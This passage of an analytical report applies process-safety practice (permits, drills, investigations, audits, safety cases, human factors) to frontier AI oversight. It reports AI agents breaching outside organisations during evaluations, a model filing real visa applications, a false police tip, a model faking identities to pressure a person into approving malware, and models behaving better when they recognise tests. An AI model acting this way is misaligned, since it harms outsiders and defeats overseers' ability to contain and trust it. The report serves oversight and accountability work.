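
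OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its monitors' ability to recognise the same kinds of behaviour, so it is much weaker evidence that the monitors would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

### Permits, isolation and contractors

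Maintenance is dangerous partly because workers have to open or disable equipment that normally protects them. A permit to work authorises one job, in one place, for a limited time. It lists the hazards and precautions and names who must approve the start of work and who takes the equipment back afterwards. Before the job begins, workers isolate the equipment by locking valves shut or, if the danger is great enough, by bolting a solid plate across the pipe. They then test whether the isolation holds.

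A permit only helps if it reaches the people who need it. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, the day shift removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. The resulting leak exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people. OpenAI's leaders were in a position similar to the night shift's on July 5, because other staff had information about the message board that would have changed how the leaders understood what they were seeing.

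Running an evaluation with safeguards switched off is comparable to doing maintenance on a live plant. OpenAI found afterwards that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software used for ChatGPT. OpenAI had a good reason to leave these out, because it wanted to measure raw ability. But plant operators who disable one safeguard have to provide another until the job is done, and for this OpenAI relied mostly on isolation.

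The isolation consisted of software controls that were stricter for some workloads than for others. OpenAI says it had balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. This was like closing a valve in a process plant when the job required a plate across the pipe. The company now puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work.

Writing a permit would also have meant describing the job. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible, though neither OpenAI nor the evaluation's designers had intended this. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. A supervisor who knew that a task might be impossible could have set a time limit or given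 the agents an acceptable way to report failure.

Like OpenAI, other developers have failed to contain their tests. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic reported in July that its models had breached three organisations during such tests since April.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a later disclosure by Anthropic about a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. The instructions referred to a practice form, but evidently no barrier kept the model away from the live one. A process safety engineer would not consider a valve isolated if it had a "do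 not open" sign but no lock.

On July 18, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The model's job was to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. A permit has to name the place of work, so nobody could have written one for this job without first narrowing the choice of websites.

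Plants have separate rules for contractors, who may not know a site's dangers. Under the OSHA rule, the employer checks a contractor's safety record and explains the hazards, while the contractor makes sure its workers have the right training. AI developers have a similar relationship with outside evaluators. In summer 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The model created false identities to pressure a real person into approving its attempts to install malicious software. Anthropic found it very hard to divert the model, even after telling it that real developers were involved.

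In that case, the developer knew the model best, but the evaluator ran the test. A contractor rule would require the developer to explain how the model behaves when it is stuck, and the evaluator to show that the test cannot affect outsiders.

The closest equivalent to a permit system is OpenAI's procedure for returning models to use after the breach. OpenAI approves one workload at a time, with conditions on the environment, network access, monitoring and review, and it did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations. A plant's work permit is valid only if an authorised person has signed it, but when OpenAI published its report in August, it was still clarifying who had the authority to approve a restart after such an incident.

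### Emergency plans and drills

An emergency plan sets out who raises the alarm, who takes command, how people escape and how the site warns its neighbours. Under the Seveso directive, the operator of a site with the largest quantities of dangerous substances writes a plan for the site, and the public authorities write one for the surrounding area. Both must test their plans at least every three years, because a test can reveal faults that are not obvious on paper, such as a telephone number that nobody answers.

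NVIDIA made the strongest commitment to drills in SaferAI's study. It scored 75% for escalation procedures because it promised "regular safety drills" to stress-test its emergency plans. Anthropic and G42 scored 50% for defining how they would respond to incidents, and Anthropic's procedures would include pausing training and restricting access to models. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. These scores do not show whether NVIDIA has held any drills or corrected any problems they revealed.

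The July breach suggests that drills should measure how long staff take to find and stop every running copy of a model. On July 20 OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but they later found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. A similar failure at a refinery would be discovering during a fire that the emergency stop did not reach one of the units. At the end of August OpenAI was still developing tools to halt all evaluations of a given type across its systems.

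OpenAI had an incident response plan, but the agents' behaviour did not fit its categories well. Security staff could recognise a compromised server, but alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue unintended aims, were better able to interpret the messages between agents. The company is adding a procedure for such cases that will specify which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who may stop the work, isolate systems or notify outsiders.

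Warning people who may be affected by an incident is harder for an AI developer than for a chemical company. A chemical company knows which schools and houses are downwind of its plant, but an agent with internet access can reach almost any organisation. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer cannot rehearse with every organisation that might be affected, but it can practise identifying a system's owner and reaching someone who can act.

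Hoefer reports that in October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. The practices are voluntary, but they may give developers a common starting point.

### What an investigation must establish

The OSHA rule requires employers to investigate incidents that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of chemicals. The investigation must begin within 48 hours and include someone who knows the process. The report must identify the contributing factors and make recommendations, and the employer must record how it resolves the recommendations. Investigators usually look beyond the immediate cause, such as a failed valve, to ask why nobody had repaired it and why managers had allowed that to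 continue. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency independent of the companies and the regulators, can also investigate.

At a process plant, the events of late May and June 27 would have counted as near misses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that, according to OpenAI's report, the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI investigated the outage promptly, and on July 6 it told the maker of the affected software about a flaw. But it treated the event mainly as a security problem in one service, so it repaired the service without establishing what the agents had been doing.

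The two reports published in August answer some of the questions an accident investigation should settle.

| Question | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Detailed chronology from April to July | Detailed account of July 7–13 |
| How much damage was there? | Lists the systems and data affected | Outside the scope |
| Why did the agents behave as they did? | Examines their training and the evaluation | Examines their reasoning during the attack, but not how training produced it |
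| Why did the safeguards fail? | Describes technical weaknesses | Outside the scope |
| Why did staff not stop it earlier? | Records the missed signals, with a further review under way | Outside the scope |
| Will the corrections work? | Gives its own plan and estimates | Outside the scope |

The most important gap is in the fifth row. OpenAI records that on-call staff saw no need to stop the run on June 27, but does not explain why in its account of that day. They might have lacked the authority to stop it, thought such behaviour normal in a hacking test, or worried about delaying the research. Each explanation would need a different remedy. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, so it may explain this later.

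METR's work was partly independent of OpenAI. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any non-public information. METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

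The investigators could not read all the records themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR didn't catch it lying but could not rule it out. Plant investigators also depend on witnesses who may have something to hide, but they don't normally ask those witnesses to summarise the evidence.

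Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts METR's analysis at 91 pages and OpenAI's report at 37. Even METR's analysis covers only about a week in detail. One reader, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, called for access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. That would be a better model for the questions METR could not examine, although an investigator would need specialist staff and the power to preserve large amounts of data quickly.

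METR wants future investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions about which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the planned corrections would address its causes. METR acknowledges that such investigations could take weeks or months. These questions are mainly about the model, and a process-safety investigator would also ask about the organisation. Tracing the attack to a training run could explain why the agents were inclined to cheat, but it would not explain why the evaluation was still running two weeks after the June alert.

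### Reporting to governments

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it, but took much longer to report an incident in Australia. In June, one of its agents gained access to data from Services Australia, the agency that administers the Medicare health scheme, and from three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relies on The Guardian. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the privacy consequences minor, but the authorities could not make their own assessment during the weeks when only OpenAI knew.

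Some incidents become known only because outsiders look for them. The research group Transluce reported in September that AI agents had made crude attempts in May and June to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives, but it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports such incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety across the industry.

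The Hugging Face breach exposed gaps in two of those regimes. Californian officials said it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent external investigation. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. A process-safety regulator would be uneasy about a threshold based only on actual harm, because a near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster with much less harm.

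Governments have begun to respond. Australia has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider compulsory reporting within set deadlines. It also plans to create an AI safety regulator and will consider requiring companies to allow independent assessments of their models. In the United States, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement, as reported by Axios, did not specify how the government would monitor compliance or punish a company that failed to report an incident. The group has since put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process.

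## Assurance through audits, indicators and safety cases

Before OpenAI restarted training in October 2026, it tested its own repairs and decided they were good enough. Plant operators also test their own repairs, but auditors and government inspectors may then check the work. Assurance includes four activities that people often confuse, partly because AI developers call several of them "evaluation".

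| Activity | Question | On a plant | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Does this safeguard work? | Closing a shutdown valve to see whether it seals | Trying to get a harmful request past a filter |
| Monitoring indicators | Is control getting better or worse? | Counting overdue inspections each month | Counting agents' attempts to leave their test environment |
| Auditing | Do people follow the rules and keep the company's promises? | Comparing maintenance records with the schedule | Checking whether a release followed the safety framework |
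| Making a safety case | Does the evidence add up to acceptable safety? | Writing a safety report for the regulator | Justifying the training or release of a model |

A good result in one assurance activity can't replace another activity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, in six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that the version it released blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified. However, AISI couldn't properly test that final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The test succeeded in exposing a fault, but the public had only OpenAI's claim that the fault was fixed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations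 as additional evidence for claims about a model, a more modest role than certifying that the model is safe.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts past harm, such as fires and leaks. A leading indicator, such as the share of relief valves overdue for inspection, measures the condition of safeguards before harm occurs. Plants need leading indicators because major accidents are too rare for managers to judge safety by. A refinery that averages one serious accident every ten years has a 61% chance of going five years without one, and its managers could mistake this luck for improvement.

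The American Petroleum Institute published the best-known scheme, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010, five years after the Texas City explosion. It sorts indicators into four tiers, from the most lagging to the most leading. The last column of the table below suggests what an AI developer could count.

| Tier | What a plant counts | Possible AI measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences, such as a death, a large fire or an evacuation | A model causes serious harm outside the company |
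| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | An agent enters an outsider's system but does little damage |
| 3 | Challenges to the safeguards, such as exceeding a safe operating limit or triggering a shutdown | An agent escapes one layer of isolation and a second layer stops it; testers get past a filter |
| 4 | Performance of the management system, such as overdue actions and missed training | Evaluations past their deadline; known flaws not yet repaired; severe alerts that nobody assessed in time |

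Companies use the first two tiers to compare themselves with other companies and report to the public. The lower tiers are mainly for a site's own managers, since a useful measure at one plant may mean little at another. To make the comparison fair, companies divide the number of events by the hours worked and multiply by 200,000, roughly the hours 100 full-time employees work in a year. For example, three Tier 1 events in six million hours give a rate of 0.1.

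For an AI developer, the number of agent tasks or agent hours would be a better denominator than staff hours, because a few researchers can run thousands of agents. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Without a shared definition of an incident and a common denominator, nobody can tell from that number whether OpenAI has incidents more often than its competitors or has only looked harder for them.

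Near misses are the most promising of these measures but also the easiest to misread. Suppose agents try to leave their environment 200 times in a month and monitors catch 20% of the attempts, so the company records 40. The next month, agents make 150 attempts, but better monitors catch 60% of them, so the company records 90. The recorded count has more than doubled even though attempts have fallen by a quarter. A developer should therefore publish the count together with an estimate of how many attempts its monitors miss. It could make this estimate by planting known examples of bad behaviour in the records and checking how many the monitors flag. METR has already stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and has a preliminary agreement to assess them again.

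Overdue actions are easier to count because the company sets the deadlines. The round of evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024 would count as one. The age of unresolved warnings could be even more useful. An OpenAI team first saw the agents' message board about six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face on July 11. A monthly list of unexplained alerts, oldest first, could have alerted senior managers to the message board if someone had logged it.

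If executives treat each failure found in testing as a bad mark, testers have a reason to try less hard. A better measure is how long the company takes to repair a failure and confirm the repair with a fresh test. By that measure, AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would still have counted as unresolved at release, because nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the fix.

### Internal and external audit

An audit compares what people do with what they should be doing. Under the OSHA rule, an employer must audit its compliance at least every three years, respond to each finding and keep the two latest reports. The auditors may be the employer's own staff. Large companies usually have an internal audit team that reports to the board, so that managers can't suppress findings about their own work.

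AI developers have promised little assurance of this kind. Stelling and colleagues report that seven of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored zero on internal audit. A company may have internal auditors whom its framework doesn't mention, but outsiders then have no promise to rely on. All twelve also scored zero for committing not to interfere with the findings of outside reviewers. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

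Outside reviewers have still published unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) examined the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR was assessing the argument for the conclusion, which could still be true. But a reader without access to the evidence would have struggled to make the same criticism.

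METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. The exercise covered one month and one kind of risk, so it was closer to a joint inspection than a full audit, but it included models that the public could not use.

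### Four levels of assurance

An AI audit can be anything from three weeks with a public product to years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; use of several model versions and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
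| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews and deeper access to the main systems | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, broken promises in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
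| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks built into the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The first level was already the best current practice when the paper appeared in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the second level would be practical by mid-2026, the third perhaps in early 2027 and the fourth perhaps in late 2027, if investment in the necessary technology began soon. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level, $1 million or more for the second and several million dollars a year for the top two, which are small sums for companies that spend billions on computing.

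The levels also address a problem that plant auditors know well, in which an audit is done correctly but examines the wrong thing. An auditor might find a company's best-known model well controlled while a riskier one runs internally. For example, an audit limited to OpenAI's released products would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A company might also relax a filter or add a tool after an auditor has tested a model. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and the conclusions to lapse when those conditions change.

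The scheme borrows its terms from financial auditing, a mature profession, but auditing AI safety frameworks is new. Financial auditors work to detailed accounting standards, whereas an auditor of a safety framework would often have only vague promises to check. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now carry out such assessments. They know the practical obstacles better than most, but they also stand to benefit if the field grows.

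### What companies must do and what they have promised

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. Because the pledge allows either one, a company could meet it by hiring someone to test a model, without letting anyone check whether the company had followed its own framework.

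States have also taken up the subject, Illinois in Senate Bill 315 and California through a registry of auditors. Legislation, unlike a pledge, can bind a developer that would prefer not to take part. A registry shows which auditors are qualified but does not by itself oblige a developer to hire one. The EU Code of Practice already requires its signatories to have outsiders evaluate their models, with the exemptions described earlier.

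In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both went further than the accord by promising to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The table shows what the two companies had arranged by late November.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company hardware, offices and access to internal systems; Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
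| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited access; publication needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that one run |
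| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. It has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence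 and publish their reasoned conclusions. METR's arrangement looks like an AAL-2 audit as Brundage and colleagues describe it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company announced them as a pilot on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't see the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

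The restriction on conversations could weaken the reports more than the redactions do. Apollo may not publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Plant auditors learn much from operators' passing remarks, such as that a particular alarm is always ringing, and employees are less likely to make such remarks in conversations that the company has to approve.

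Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. So OpenAI has commissioned tests of its models and reviews of its own testing, but no compliance audit. Transluce may come closer to one in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to examine how test results affect model release decisions.

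Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Plants also pay many of their own auditors, so payment alone does not disqualify Accenture, but a consultancy with a larger contract to lose is in a weaker position to deliver bad news.

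By December 2026, METR was working inside Anthropic and had published a report in November on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. OpenAI had signed its agreements, but its assessors had not yet reported. The companies had chosen every evaluator themselves, and they could end the arrangements without violating the accord's text as long as they found another auditor or evaluator.

### Peer review in the nuclear industry

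American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to inspect one another, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that March. Only one company had had the accident, but public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, many of whose members work at other companies' plants, spends around two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews, interviewing staff and comparing what it sees with the industry's standards of excellence. INPO then discusses its findings with the company's executives and gives the plant a rating. It does not publish the rating, but the chief executives of the other operators learn of it, so a poor one can be embarrassing. A poor rating can also be expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer takes ratings into account.

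The reviewers can notice things that a general auditor would miss, because they do the same job at their own plants. They also take ideas back. But INPO works alongside a regulator that can close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote bluntly to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

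Akhil Bhardwaj studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, he proposes that AI developers evaluate each other's models before release, share safety information securely, agree on limits for certain capabilities and let independent third parties audit compliance. He reports that Elon Musk has suggested peer review before advanced models are released, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

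Bhardwaj accepts that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and that a reactor is harder to hide than a model's weights. He also warns that companies could use a peer-review body to keep out new competitors or avoid regulation. He thinks such a body would work only with public authority behind it, a view the Peach Bottom case supports.

Competition is a greater obstacle than he acknowledges. When INPO began, most American nuclear operators were regional monopolies, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning anything that would win customers. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn what a competitor wants to know. The developers could limit peer review to subjects where secrecy matters less, such as isolating test environments, responding to alerts and shutting down every copy of a model. The companies also had the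 most to learn from each other on those subjects in 2026. INPO's confidentiality would be harder to copy, because embedded evaluation is supposed to inform the public, who could not use a secret rating.

### Safety cases

Tests, indicators and audits produce evidence, but someone has to decide whether it is enough. In a safety case, the organisation that creates the risk must argue in writing that the evidence is sufficient. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They spread to British offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha inquiry, and an operator there needs the regulator to accept its safety case before running a platform.

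A safety case breaks a broad statement such as "this system is safe enough" into smaller claims. Each claim needs evidence and an argument explaining why the evidence supports it. Here is a simplified example for a model's hacking ability.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help |
| Argument | Every such attack requires the attacker to find a way in, gain wider access and avoid detection. A model that cannot do one of these, even with good tools and many attempts, cannot complete the attack |
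| Evidence | Results of tests on each step; records of the tools and number of attempts; proof that the tested model is the one in use |
| Assumption | The model did its best in the tests |

The argument lets critics challenge the claim. A critic might know of an attack that avoids one of the steps, or ask whether the tests were as hard as a real network. Feakins and colleagues found that a published sketch of an AI safety case omitted the argument. The sketch stated that "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and attached evidence directly to that claim, so a reader could see that the tests had gone well but not why that should rule out every new kind of attack.

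A broader criticism is that AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. Engineers in other industries start the case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and the final tests are one part of the argument for its safety. An AI developer following this practice would have to explain its choice of training data and methods, as well as report that testers found nothing alarming in the finished model.

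In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should be required for frontier training. This addresses part of the complaint, because the safety case would have to exist before the model did. OpenAI already has its own safety cases and is giving Transluce some of the documentation.

The value of such a requirement would depend on who had to accept the case. Britain's offshore regulator has staff who can challenge an operator's engineers, but few governments have people who could do the same for frontier training. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 gives an idea of what the job involves. METR received an unredacted text and later a revised version, and it planned to publish a further review if the final public text differed in ways that affected its opinions. It could criticise the report but had no power to stop Anthropic from using the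 model.

Safety cases can also fail. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. The document was long, and an independent adviser had supported it. Safety engineers call this kind of safety case "paper safety". An AI developer would face the same temptation to assume safety if it wrote the case after deciding on a training run, under pressure from customers and competitors.

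Some AI researchers reject safety cases for a related reason. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides seem to object to a document written to confirm a decision. One protection is to have someone else write the strongest case against the system. METR's review of Anthropic's survey did this in part.

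### When a model recognises a test

The hacking example ends by assuming that the model performed as well as it could. That assumption would be unnecessary on a plant, because a shutdown valve works the same way whether or not it is being tested. People do behave better when an auditor is watching, and machines can be programmed to do something similar. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers programmed that deception deliberately, whereas an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

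Models can often tell tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would give 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. These models are now well over a year old, and there is little reason to expect their more capable successors to do worse.

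Recognising a test affects how a model behaves. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that special training had reduced covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. After the training, the model's written reasoning also included more remarks that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks, the model misbehaved more. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model recognising that it might be in a test, and the results don't show how much would remain in ordinary use.

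Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose output mentioned being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment. The company looked for patterns inside the model associated with recognising a test and suppressed them. Misbehaviour then increased in some cases but stayed fairly low. This result is better evidence than the original test, although it depends on the company having found the right patterns. The 13% figure also excludes any transcripts in which the model recognised the test without mentioning it.

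Making tests more realistic helps, but it becomes harder as models improve. It can also be dangerous, as Anthropic discovered when a model meant to practise on a copy of a visa form submitted the real one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings.

OpenAI's current response is to look beyond tests. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting control, whether strong tests provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during real work inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Gathering evidence from real work is like measuring a car's exhaust on the road rather than in a laboratory. However, this evidence covers only the opportunities that have arisen, and a model may seldom get a chance to do something catastrophic. It also depends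 on OpenAI being able to detect the model's reasoning, because finding no attempts in the records would mean very little if a model could plan without leaving readable traces.

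## Human-factors assumptions when the hazard is software and model behaviour

Audits, alerts and test records prevent accidents only if somebody notices what they contain and acts on it. Human factors is the element that covers whether people can do that, and the IChemE Safety Centre lists it as a separate competence topic. The discipline developed around cockpits, valves and control rooms, and some of its assumptions no longer hold when the hazard is a model that writes and runs its own commands.

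### Human error on a plant

HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) ranks the organisation above the job and the individual as an influence on how people behave at work, although designers and investigators often overlook the organisation's influence. For example, an operator's tiredness may look like an individual problem when the organisation's roster caused it.

HSE also divides human failures into unintentional errors, which can be slips, lapses or mistakes, and deliberate violations. The first three plant examples below are HSE's, and the last column gives possible equivalents for someone supervising an AI agent.

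| Failure | What happens | On a plant | When supervising an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Someone intends the right action but does another | A chemist transposes two figures, a reaction gets 70% of the base it needs, and the explosion destroys the plant | A developer approves the wrong request in a queue |
| Lapse | Someone forgets a step | A tanker driver answers a telephone and then drives away with the hose attached | A developer forgets to restore a permission setting after a test |
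| Mistake | Someone does the wrong thing believing it is right | An operator ignores high-level alarms because the tank usually takes 30 minutes to fill, not knowing that it now has a wider inlet pipe | A reviewer approves a familiar command without knowing that the script it runs has changed |
| Violation | Someone knowingly breaks a rule | A fitter skips a check to finish the job on time | A user turns off approval requests that the company's rules require |

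The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training helps with mistakes. It can't eliminate slips and lapses, which happen in tasks that people do almost without thinking, but better design can make these errors rarer or less harmful. HSE says violations are rarely malicious. They usually come from a wish to get the job done, and often from rules or equipment that make the proper method impractical.

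### Estimating the chance of an error

A layer-of-protection analysis needs a probability for every layer, including a person's response to an alarm. One way to estimate it is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams proposed in 1985. The analyst decides which of nine generic tasks the job most resembles and starts with the error rate for that task. The analyst then raises the rate for each condition that makes errors more likely. HEART gives each condition a maximum multiplier, *E*, and the analyst judges what proportion of the maximum effect, *P*, applies:

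error probability = base rate × [(*E₁* − 1)*P₁* + 1] × [(*E₂* − 1)*P₂* + 1] × …

The Energy Institute's *Human reliability analysis* (2011) applies the method to a crane carrying a container over a production area, where a dropped load could break pipes and release flammable gas. The base rate is three errors in 1,000 lifts. Extreme time pressure can multiply that rate by 11, but the team judged that the pressure was not extreme and chose a factor of 6 (*P* = 0.5). This gave 18 errors in 1,000 lifts, which the team considered unacceptable. It recommended relieving the time pressure, improving communication and changing the procedure for checking the lifting equipment.

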